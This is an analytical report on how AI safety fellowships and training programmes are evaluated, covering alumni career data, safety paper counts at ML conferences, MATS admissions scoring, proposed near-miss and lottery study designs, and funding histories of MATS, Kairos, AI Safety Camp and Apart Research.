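Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes that could lead straight to a job, including Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, and PIBBSS, which recruits people with or near a PhD. Clay went through their profiles and found that 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. In all, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so 13 must have done one both before and after.

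| Fellowship | Alumni found | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |

ERA's fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the pattern at MATS was the reverse. ERA therefore seems to come earlier in people's careers than its selectivity would suggest. Among the larger programmes, Talos had the highest share of fellows who also did another fellowship, at nearly a third. The percentages for Tarbell and IAPS mean very little because they are based on one person and four people respectively.

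Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, since none of the nine fellowships is much more senior than most of the others. A repeat place at MATS costs donors as much as a first one and may take a spot from a newcomer. It also uses more of the mentors' time, which is harder to replace than money.

A commenter with access to MATS's data found that about 10% of each cohort had done MATS before. The commenter didn't think this was particularly bad and compared it to students doing internships at several companies before they graduate. Another commenter saw a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six.

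Moves between programmes support this view more for technical research than for governance. Clay's strongest technical links were between MATS and SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (nine) and ARENA (seven). Those three are part-time or introductory, so someone who does one of them and then MATS is following the usual order. In governance, the strongest links were between GovAI and ERA (13), IAPS (nine) and Talos (seven), which are much closer in level. A second three-month policy project may teach a fellow something new or provide a supervisor who knows a different government, but it may also just provide an income until a job comes up.

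One reader wondered how many fellows return mainly for the money and would do better with a grant. Knowing this would help tell waste from a normal transition. The second fellowship was probably worth its cost if people who do two get jobs that people with one can't. If they get similar jobs six months later, some of them probably needed only an income or an introduction. Clay's records could help, but they don't include people's reasons for applying a second time.

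The true rates of repetition are probably higher than 12.4% and 11.1%. Clay expected people to leave less competitive programmes off their LinkedIn profiles, and current fellows haven't had time to do a second one. The counts for small programmes are also uncertain. The table lists only four IAPS alumni who did another fellowship, but Clay's list of links shows nine moves between IAPS and GovAI alone.

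Clay's most quoted result is that about 80% of fellows still work in AI safety, but it is also the least certain. Clay extracted the data quickly with AI tools and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition to settle cases such as the roughly 30 fellows in non-safety roles at frontier labs. Clay described the figure as only a rough indication.

The dataset covers perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. Clay found 218 MATS alumni, while MATS counts 446. A commenter suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and no longer mentioned a programme that new employers wouldn't recognise, although some senior people may have stopped listing it to avoid unwanted messages. If only half the missing alumni still work in AI safety, then 60% to 65% of all alumni do.

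Arb Research began with people known to have attended the camp and counted anyone who left no public record as unpublished, so the camp's figures probably understate how many people stayed in the field. Clay's figures probably overstate it, because the sample included only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. A programme that wants a fair conversion rate needs to start from its full list of participants and report how many it couldn't find.

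### Safety papers at three conferences

Researchers have also traced papers back to the organisations behind them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, published in July 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as AI safety, general capabilities, fairness and ethics, or truthfulness and reliability. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

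| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The researchers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for the names of known safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then classified each name as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and chose one primary organisation for each paper, which had presumably led the work. By this count, MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

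MATS's position depends partly on different rules for companies and fellowships. A company could be the primary organisation only if its own staff led the paper, while a fellowship could be primary even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements. If a MATS fellow wrote a paper with a mentor from Google DeepMind, gave a university as their affiliation and thanked MATS at the end, MATS would get the paper and Google DeepMind wouldn't. When the researchers counted every paper with at least one author from an organisation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

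Counting acknowledgements makes sense because fellows often have no employer to name, or name the university they will return to, so affiliations alone would miss much of what a fellowship supports. But an acknowledgement doesn't show whether the programme made the paper possible or only paid for some computing. The ranking is also very close. If three of the 48 papers were credited to other organisations, MATS would fall behind Mila, whose total is high partly because the rules were deliberately lenient towards non-companies.

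MATS's papers make up about 2% of all the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. That is a large share for a programme only a few years old, but most of the growth in safety papers has come from elsewhere. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to one of the tracked organisations or funders. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers whose full text the researchers could find had such a link. Over the same period, the number of papers with no visible link rose from four to 804.

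Those 804 papers don't show that training programmes were unnecessary. Some of their authors may have taken a course or belonged to a student group, which people rarely acknowledge in a paper. Others may have chosen the subject after reading work by someone from MATS. The researchers estimated that their search missed about 10% of affiliations, and their list of organisations was incomplete. Even a generous correction for these gaps would leave most of the papers outside the tracked organisations, so a programme can't treat the growth in safety research as evidence of its own success. Many researchers probably turned to the subject because language models had become powerful and widely used.

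The researchers concluded that the field should now focus more on the quality and relevance of research, rather than only adding papers and people. BlueDot, which trains people, funded the project through its small-grants programme, so the conclusion did not obviously suit its funder.

A broader definition of AI safety gives a much higher count of papers. The definition in *How we define AI safety tools*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), includes research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. That could cover a study of whether a medical scanner's software still works in a new hospital. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The three conferences accepted 585 safety papers in those years. ETO also covers far more journals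 and conferences, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

ETO's figures also show slower growth and a different ranking. American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose about 40-fold. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers. A fellowship that ranks first in a narrow count of conference papers may not rank near the top of a broad one.

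### Work that leaves no public record

Publication records miss most policy work. Only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers were about policy and governance, so a GovAI fellow who went on to advise a minister would almost certainly not appear. The records also miss work on some technical subjects. Only nine papers were about AI control, although BlueDot teaches it and Redwood Research specialises in it. The conference study leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much of the field's research appears.

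Counting conference papers understates the output of even the most productive programmes. In autumn 2025 MATS reported that its researchers had co-authored more than 115 papers, over twice as many as the conference study credits to it up to mid-2026. Companies also keep some of their best work private. Arb Research considered Lucius Bushnaq the most influential of the people who called AI Safety Camp pivotal. He went to Apollo Research, where a count of papers may capture little of his work.

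The quality of research is even harder to trace. Arb Research decided not to judge it, partly because it is often unclear how much a piece of work improves safety and how much it makes AI more capable. Citations are a common substitute. MATS reports more than 5,200 citations for its papers, an average of about 45 each, and an h-index of 32, meaning that at least 32 papers have 32 or more citations. But citations also depend on how popular a subject is and how well known the co-authors are, and MATS's mentors are among the best-known people in the field.

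A critic of the camp assessment argued that a few researchers produce most of the value, so evaluators should estimate the total value of alumni's research and not just count people. If so, the average cost per researcher can be very misleading. Suppose seven of the eight people in Holton's strict group each produce one unit of useful research and the eighth produces 50. If the eighth would have joined the field anyway, the camp's effect falls from 57 units to 7, although the conversion rate barely changes. Linsefors agreed that the most successful alumni matter a great deal and said she had asked for interviews with them in a second report. She was less certain how well they would have done without the camp.

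These studies can't settle that question because they include only people who took part. Growth in the field may explain part of the change, as it may in BlueDot's before-and-after comparison. Safety papers at the three conferences nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2023.

The studies also don't show whether an employer would have found someone just as good. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters points out that finding out would mean asking employers, which none of the 17 programmes in the audit had publicly done. The closest evidence she found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements where the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

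Evaluators could trace rejected applicants with little extra work. Arb Research traced 101 AI Safety Camp participants using only names and public records. The same search on rejected applicants would have shown how many of them published for the first time without attending the camp.

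## What selection data and near-miss comparisons can show

Alumni records don't show whether a programme trains people well or admits people who would have done well anyway. Tracing rejected applicants would help to answer this. Admissions data show how good a programme is at picking people, but measuring what it added requires a comparison with similar people who didn't attend.

### How MATS scored its applicants

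The fullest admissions data come from MATS (2026), a collection of 31 analyses of applications to five MATS cohorts, dated 10 May 2026. It names no author, and MATS doesn't appear to have acknowledged it publicly. It probably came from someone at or close to the programme, because the writer had applicants' test scores and mentors' private ratings, and the size of the latest cohort matches the 120 fellows and 100 mentors in MATS's *Summer 2026*. But parts of the text contradict the tables, and the technical notes mention a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that an AI model did some of the work.

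For example, the summary says about 600 of roughly 2,200 applicants reached the final stage, where mentors review them, but MATS also gives a detailed count of 804 out of 2,203. Part of the gap may come from at least 118 people whom MATS sent forward despite low scores. Mentors ranked 189 of the finalists, and MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Until MATS confirms the analysis, its broad patterns deserve some weight, but its finer distinctions deserve very little.

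For the empirical track, which drew 1,683 applicants, language models graded each person's skills, and MATS combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical skills = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1 for research directly related to the applicant's chosen projects, 0.85 for a neighbouring subject and 0.60 for a distant one. A physicist with top marks for research and mathematics, 1 for machine learning, 2 for software and 3 for soft skills would score 2.3, slightly below the average finalist's 2.5. She would score 3.1 if her research were on AI safety. The formula therefore favours people who already work on the subject. That may help mentors, but they are also the applicants most likely to stay in the field without MATS.

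### How well the score predicted mentors' choices

Statisticians often judge a score like this by its AUC (area under the curve). Here, that is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom they didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants but only 0.68 among the finalists. The higher figure is partly circular because MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached the mentors, and mentors could rank only those applicants. The lower figure is a fairer test, and it means the score put the wrong person first in about one pair out of three.

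MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compares the weights its staff chose by judgement with alternatives, using data on 480 finalists. The exact weights hardly seem to matter, since the chosen weights gave an AUC of 0.67 and equal weights for all five skills gave 0.68. Weights fitted to the data reached 0.71, but that figure is inflated because the same data were used to fit and test them.

The score also missed some people mentors wanted. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants who advanced by a special route, apparently because of their coding tests. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced normally. The groups are too small to prove much, but the result is consistent with other signs that the order of applicants near a threshold is partly luck.

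### How well applications predicted later performance

Mentors' rankings are only predictions, so a better test is how mentors rated the fellows after working with them. MATS had such ratings for four earlier cohorts and compared them with applications for three of them. The table combines results from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which concerns a standard coding test, and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. In the third column, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

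| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings that all application features explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 26% |

According to the text beside these results, application features explained less than 25% of the variation in ratings in every cohort, but the accompanying table shows more than 25% in two of the three. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* gives sample sizes of 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts, whereas the detailed page gives 57 and 67.

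Even the higher percentages probably exaggerate how well applications predict performance. The later models used at least seven features to explain the ratings of fewer than 70 people. Seven columns of random numbers would "explain" more than 10% of the variation in a group that small, so the 8% for cohort 7 is about what chance alone would produce.

MATS's analyst recommended dropping the coding test, or at least giving it less weight, because it predicted admission but not performance. The data don't support going that far, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Applicants with poor coding scores usually got in because something else about them was impressive, and those other strengths can hide a real benefit of coding skill. The test might still identify people who would struggle, but the ratings would barely show it because hardly any of those people become fellows. The same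 problem affects a work test designed by Anthropic, on which applicants' performance had almost no relationship to their MATS score (a correlation of 0.05 among 87 people).

The ratings are an imprecise measure too. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though MATS changed its admissions process in that time. The quality of fellows may have been stable, or mentors may have judged each fellow against the others in the cohort.

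Publications are easier to count, but some of those listed as alumni achievements probably reflect ability and habits that people brought with them. In the two most recent cohorts covered by MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the best predictor of whether a fellow published was the reviewers' score for their earlier publication record. This evidence is limited, because one cohort had 21 people and the other had been out of the programme for only about six months.

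Applications could predict fellows' performance this poorly even if the good results came from selection rather than training. Every fellow had passed the same demanding selection, so the fellows may differ little from one another and still differ greatly from the 2,000 people MATS rejected. Ratings can also vary because one fellow had a better project or a more compatible mentor. The data include no ratings of people who didn't take part, so they can't be used to measure what MATS adds.

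They do suggest where to look, because if programmes can't reliably order applicants of similar quality, some rejected applicants must be very like some admitted ones. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites another example, in which a senior researcher re-rated 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average barely moved, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point out of ten. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

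### Near-miss comparisons

A near-miss comparison follows applicants just above and just below an admission cut-off. Suppose a fellowship admits everyone who scores at least 70. Eighteen months later, 60% of the people who scored 70 to 72 work in AI safety, compared with 48% of those who scored 67 to 69. If the two groups were alike when they applied, the fellowship's effect is about 12 percentage points.

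An applicant who scores 71 is probably a little stronger than one who scores 68, so evaluators often use a refinement called regression discontinuity. They draw one trend line through the outcomes below the cut-off and another through those above it, then measure the jump between the two lines at the cut-off. Thomas-Walters recommends this design and points to studies of early-career research grants and of the accelerator Start-Up Chile as models. The Start-Up Chile study is especially relevant because the accelerator gave all its firms money but only some of them mentoring, so researchers could examine money and mentoring separately. A similar study in AI safety could compare fellows with people who received only a grant.

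Programmes could do much of this with records they already have. Thomas-Walters suggests using public profiles to count who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Mentors would not have to accept anyone new. But applicants supplied their data for a different purpose, so a programme would need their consent or a documented legal justification, and should remove names before the analysis.

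At MATS, finalists who had only just passed the score threshold almost never received a mentor's ranking, let alone an offer. Comparing them with people who had just missed it would therefore compare two groups of rejected applicants. The 63 people on the waiting list make a better comparison group for the 126 who received offers. But mentors ranked applicants for reasons that the scores don't capture, and some people on the waiting list may have received places later. An evaluator could reduce the first problem by comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the next person on that mentor's list.

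Rejected applicants can still get training by reapplying to MATS or joining another programme. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of new applicants. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, one fellow in the autumn 2026 cohort describes being turned down by Astra, an OpenAI fellowship and eight of nine MATS streams before the ninth accepted them. A near-miss comparison would therefore measure MATS against whatever people do instead, including other fellowships. That is useful to a donor deciding whether to fund MATS, but it could greatly understate what all the programmes achieve together.

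Competition for jobs causes the opposite error, making the comparison overstate the fellowship's effect on the field. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-misses apply for the same 60 posts. Without the fellowship, each group would get 30. With it, fellows get 45 and near-misses 15. The comparison shows an effect of 30 percentage points, although the same 60 posts are filled either way. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they appoint someone, what they would have done if that person hadn't applied.

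Someone who had worked with the bootcamp organiser ML4Good raised another difficulty in the discussion of Thomas-Walters's proposal. The 15th and 16th candidates for a course are much alike, but the course exists mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study would never compare one of those three with a similar person who did not attend. When someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism asked whether the design would miss the effect on exceptional fellows, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cut-off. This is plausible for whether someone enters the field, but less convincing for how good their work becomes, because an excellent mentor might help an outstanding researcher more than an average one. A funder could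 use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not to settle whether the programme should exist.

### Lotteries and staggered starts

If a programme fills some or all of its places by lottery among qualified applicants, evaluators can compare the lottery's winners and losers without having to assume that the two groups were alike. Ability, motivation and luck should balance out between them if enough people take part.

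Selective programmes in other fields have found ways to allocate places by lottery without admitting unqualified applicants. J-PAL is a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, and its *Randomization's capacity for flexibility* describes a planned lottery for the training programme Pursuit. Applicants agree to the study at the start, then go through online assessments, a workshop, a team exercise and an interview. Only those who pass every stage enter the lottery. COOP Careers' *Randomized control trial FAQs* explains a similar lottery to applicants for a fellowship that helps underemployed graduates find better jobs.

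Ryan Kidd gave several reasons why a lottery would be difficult for MATS. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best ones want to work only with the strongest applicants. A slightly weaker fellow could waste the time of a mentor whom MATS can't replace. Kidd also thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and the programme's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

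These are good reasons not to assign fellows to mentors at random. They are weaker objections to a lottery for each mentor's last place, between two people the mentor names and would be equally happy to supervise. If a mentor can't name two such people, MATS can leave that place out of the study. The delay is also less of a problem than it seems, because MATS was already planning new residencies that last up to two years.

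It is harder to settle whether a lottery is fair. One participant in the discussion thought it wrong that a programme's best applicant could lose a place by chance. Another argued that when the ranking is mostly noise, an openly announced lottery is at least as fair as pretending to know the order, and might reduce bias. A programme could guarantee places to its clear favourites and draw lots among the rest, but the lottery would then not measure the programme's effect on the favourites.

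The same person suggested giving losers a certificate to show that they had qualified. This would lessen their disappointment, but it would also give the comparison group part of what a fellowship provides, since employers value the selection as well as the training. The comparison could still be useful, because if losers with certificates found jobs as quickly as fellows did, the fellowship's main benefit would probably be its value as a credential.

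With a staggered start, everyone in the study eventually gets a place. A programme could admit 100 people and randomly assign each to start now or in the next cohort. Until the second group starts, it serves as an untrained comparison group. This seems fairer than a lottery for places, but MATS's cohorts are only about four months apart, which is too short a wait to observe effects that take a year. Some people would also take another job while they waited. The design is better suited to expansion to new locations. If Kairos, which supports nearly 100 student groups, wanted to add 40 universities over two years, it could randomly choose which 20 went first, then count how many students from each set had entered the field by the time the other 20 began.

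No AI safety programme appears to have published a study of any of these kinds. The closest that Thomas-Walters found was a 2024 survey of people who attended effective altruism conferences. It compared attendees' changes over time with those of another group, but didn't use the conferences' admissions decisions. After reading the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had previously shown only to a funder, and said it aimed to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but never published the results. Outsiders can't tell whether those investigations looked at rejected applicants.

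### What randomised studies found elsewhere

Observational data can mislead evaluators about whether a programme works. Azzam, Bates and Fairris (2022) studied a "learning community" that an American public research university hoped would keep first-year students from dropping out. They found no detectable effect among students who agreed to take part in a lottery, but when they applied standard statistical methods to observational data, the programme appeared to have a large, positive and statistically significant effect. The difference may partly reflect who agreed to the lottery, so the programme might still have helped other students.

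Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) offered high-achieving African candidates mentoring and money for applying to graduate schools abroad, and chose at random who received help. In the comparison group, 16% enrolled in Europe or North America, and help nearly doubled that share. Without a comparison group, the organisers could have credited the programme for all of the roughly 30% of participants who enrolled, although about half of them would have done so anyway.

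*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a trial of summer programmes for high-school students at an elite technical institution. Students offered places were more likely to earn science and engineering degrees. Much of the benefit seems to have come from knowing more about college applications and aiming higher. Some AI safety researchers likewise describe the value of having someone encourage them to apply.

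These results may not apply to AI safety. Universities admit thousands of students, so one more successful applicant rarely displaces someone from the comparison group, whereas safety organisations may have only a handful of openings. A degree is also a clearer outcome than "working in AI safety". And many applicants to MATS have already published research or tried to enter the field, so they may gain less from information and encouragement than a teenager does. Together, the three studies show that selective programmes can have real effects, and that their alumni records are a poor way to tell whether they do.

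### How many people a study would need

Most AI safety programmes are too small to test alone. Suppose a fellowship compares 120 people it admitted with 120 near-misses, and half of the near-misses enter the field anyway. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With n people in each group, the smallest difference that meets both standards is roughly:

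2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

For 120 people this comes to 0.18, or 18 percentage points. For the study to detect an effect reliably, the fellowship would have to raise the share entering AI safety from 50% to 68%. If the true effect were 10 points, the study would miss it about two times in three.

| People in each group | Smallest difference a study would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 60 | 26 points |
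| 120 | 18 points |
| 240 | 13 points |
| 480 | 9 points |
| 960 | 6 points |

With MATS's 126 offers and 63 near-misses on the waiting list, the smallest detectable difference rises slightly, to about 22 percentage points. Combining three cohorts of that size would lower it to about 12. These figures assume a simple comparison of two groups. Regression discontinuity needs considerably more people because it also has to estimate the trend lines.

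Much smaller effects could still justify a programme. At about $68,000 for a place at MATS, an 18-percentage-point effect would cost around $380,000 per additional person in the field. A donor willing to pay $1 million per additional person would need an effect of only about 7 points. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 800 people in each group, more than MATS has ever trained.

A small study can still be useful if evaluators report the range of plausible effects instead of declaring success or failure. If 58% of fellows and 50% of near-misses entered the field, with 120 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly lie between −5 and +21 points. That range would make a claim of a 40-point effect very hard to defend, but it wouldn't show that the fellowship failed. Programmes could also measure how many months people took to find their first job. This would test MATS's stated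 aim of speeding up careers, and it might detect a benefit that is missed by counting only how many people entered the field.

Pooling data across programmes would help most. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so neither could detect a realistic effect from one cohort. Ten programmes that each supplied 48 participants and 48 near-misses could together detect a difference of about 9 percentage points. Evaluators would need to compare each programme's participants with its own near-misses before combining the results, because someone who narrowly missed a place at MATS may be much further along than someone who narrowly got into an introductory course. They would also need one definition of "working in AI safety". The result would be an average, so it could hide one excellent programme among several that made no difference.

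A shared database would also show when someone who narrowly missed a place on one programme had become a fellow on another. Kairos is building one, called Talent Commons, to hold information about participants and job applicants who agree to share it. One reader of Thomas-Walters's proposal worried that a programme could analyse its own records in private and publish only flattering results. Another recommended that evaluators publish their definitions and methods before seeing any data, and that the people looking up applicants' careers not know who had won a place.

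## Case histories of programmes that grew, shrank or closed

Without near-miss studies, people who run or fund programmes rely heavily on the histories of earlier ones. Several organisers have publicly explained how their programmes grew, nearly ran out of money or stopped. They know things that alumni databases don't contain, such as what a funder told them privately. But some were asking for donations when they wrote, and the funders who turned them down rarely gave their own account.

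### MATS

Full-time Stanford students started MATS in 2021 as a side project in which experienced researchers mentored newcomers. Ryan Kidd, a physics PhD student at the University of Queensland, joined the pilot after two research institutes had rejected him. According to Asya Bergal, during the research phase he sent one of the organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme. They invited him onto the team, and he has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022.

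By summer 2023 MATS had 60 participants and 15 mentors, but could not fund all the places mentors were willing to offer. Its leaders gave each place to the mentor with whom they thought one more participant would achieve the most. An experienced mentor might therefore get four places before a newer one got any.

Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran that round, also reported what hadn't worked well. About a quarter of participants went to none of the four discussions in a general course on AI safety, and some mentors had told them to give it low priority. MATS employed five coaches to help with planning, motivation and careers. Participants valued this help at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, and ten people used half of the coaches' time. At the end of the programme, 75% of participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field.

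MATS decided to select applicants more strictly, offer more technical and career support, and have its coaches also help manage research. In 2023 it kept the coaches separate from anyone who assessed participants, because people may hide a problem from a mentor who helps decide whether they can stay.

Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, MATS doubled its number of participants to about 120 and increased its number of mentors from 15 to about 100, so the ratio fell from four participants per mentor to just over one. Applications rose from 461 to more than 2,200, and the acceptance rate fell from 15% to about 5%. Recruiting mentors was therefore probably at least as important to the programme's growth as finding money or applicants.

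### Kairos

Kairos grew largely by taking over work that others had started. Besides SPAR, it took on workshops for promising young people. It also took over most of the funding of university AI safety groups when Open Philanthropy closed its grant programme for them. Open Philanthropy said it liked to let other organisations make small grants when it could, but there had previously been no clear candidate for this work. It now considered Kairos's team strong and its record substantial.

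When Kairos still had only three employees, Bergal wrote that it needed early recruits who could take charge of whole areas of work. Kairos therefore had large responsibilities, and later Coefficient's $50 million, before it had hired most of the people to handle them. This problem is less serious than those of the programmes below, but still a risk, because a small team has to hire quickly while running programmes that hundreds of people depend on.

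Some of Kairos's growth did not expand the field, because its totals now include mentees and student groups that other people previously recruited or supported. It is fairer to judge Kairos by how those programmes have changed since it took charge. The growing number of university groups is a good sign, although student interest in AI was probably rising anyway.

### AI Safety Camp

Linda Linsefors started AI Safety Camp and then ran it with Remmelt Ellen. By 2023 it had held eight editions for 251 people. Some of its grants had come from FTX money, so after FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy administrators claimed it back. In June 2023 it also froze a year's salary for its three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from SFF, but could spend it only on participants'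 stipends.

In January 2024 the organisers of AI Safety Camp, which then had 130 people working on 26 projects, announced that the current edition might be the last. One donor had given €5,000 and five others had pledged $7,000 through Manifund, which would return the pledges unless they reached $28,000. A basic tenth edition would cost $58,000, almost all of it to pay two organisers for four months. A full version with stipends and a third organiser would cost $313,000.

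The organisers blamed a shortage of funders and their own lack of contact with them. The same person had evaluated the camp for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He told the organisers he had been too busy, and guessed that he wasn't very interested in most of their projects. Ellen thought the camp didn't fit Open Philanthropy's programmes, which he understood to favour university courses and highly talented young people. In early 2023, the camp had sent only a brief application to Open Philanthropy, which rejected it, to replace the frozen FTX money.

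Ellen gave two more reasons. He had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked to get a grant, and he and Linsefors were not prepared to do that. He had also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting companies that build advanced AI. He stood by the criticism but admitted that it had been "quite in your face".

#### The critics' explanation

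A critic who responded to the announcement thought there was at least a 30% chance that funders had a good reason to say no. He argued that MATS had become more prestigious and so probably attracted better people. Only two of the papers that the camp listed as its own dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. But a former participant who now works at Apollo Research pointed out that the list contained just eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen. Applications to join teams also held steady, at 229, 219 and 222 in three successive years, even as other programmes expanded.

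Linsefors replied that the camp mainly helped people develop skills, and that most of the participants' papers came later. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent researcher's account of interviews with participants and mentors, partly supports her. The researcher attributed about 35% of the camp's value to letting people test whether research suited them, 30% to helping them show others what they could do, and only 15% to the research itself. These percentages were the researcher's impressions, but they suggest that counting papers would miss most of what participants found useful. Several people said that mentors had added little, which may explain why the camp could later manage with less experienced project leads.

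Ellen's public arguments also worried the critic. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) safe, and he had shared essays by Forrest Landry arguing this. The critic considered the essays plainly unsound, and quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought most scientists would agree. The critic feared that Ellen couldn't tell good research from bad, though he said he wasn't attacking Ellen's character.

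Ellen answered that Landry's work had received $170,000 from SFF and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing it. He conceded that some of the essays had been too unpolished to share. AI Safety Camp later reported that a project in which he and Sandberg were trying to formalise the argument had received $305,000 in grants. The grants show that some funders did not dismiss the argument, though not that it is right.

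Each organiser chose projects independently, and Linsefors chose most of them. She still thought alignment was probably possible, and accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it might help and no large risk of harm. Ellen's views therefore directly affected only a minority of participants. The Apollo researcher added that Ellen had posted similar essays during his own camp, and that it had still been excellent. This is a fair defence of the camp's quality, but a funder who thinks Ellen has poor judgement may still not want to give her more influence by funding a camp she helps run.

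#### How the camp survived

The camp raised just enough for a basic tenth edition, but its organisers never received a salary for the ninth. In December 2024, a month before the tenth began, they were still looking for money for stipends. The next appeal, *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025), followed in January. Under that post, Linsefors calculated that stipends would make up 76% of the cost of a fully funded edition, so the camp could run without them on about a quarter of that budget.

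Linsefors then returned to research and stayed on as an adviser. According to AI Safety Camp, an independent researcher named Robert took over the technical projects. Ellen continued to coordinate the projects that aim to slow or stop AI development, which some funders disliked. AI Safety Camp later said the number of these projects had doubled to ten.

By AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition, in early 2026, SFF, one of the funders whose evaluator had shown little interest in the camp, was matching donations to it. The camp said up to $90,000 in matching funds remained available until the end of March. It had survived its crisis but still depended on yearly appeals, and it wanted $126,000 to run a twelfth edition, or $180,000 to plan further ahead and hire another organiser.

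### Apart Research

Apart Research, founded by Esben Kran, runs weekend research competitions open to anyone. It helps the most promising entrants develop their work, and some join a fellowship. In 2025 it asked the public for $954,800 within 21 days to keep eight staff for a year, and warned that it might otherwise have to disband the team. It said $120,000 would keep a much smaller version going.

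One of Apart's leaders explained its sudden shortage of money under *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, in reply to a donor who had taken part in one of the competitions. The Long-Term Future Fund had turned down a grant that Apart had felt confident of getting. The application had ranked second among those its investigator was handling, but it was too large for a fund that was itself short of money. The fund gave only $1.2 million in total in 2025, and Apart's annual budget would have used about 80% of that.

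Apart had planned its growth assuming that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. Its leader regretted both this and treating past grants as a guide to future ones. Apart had also spent too little time with funders in London and San Francisco. It often learned of funders' doubts only after they had decided, although it usually had answers to them. It had also left participants' personal stories out of its applications, and these stories mattered more than it had expected.

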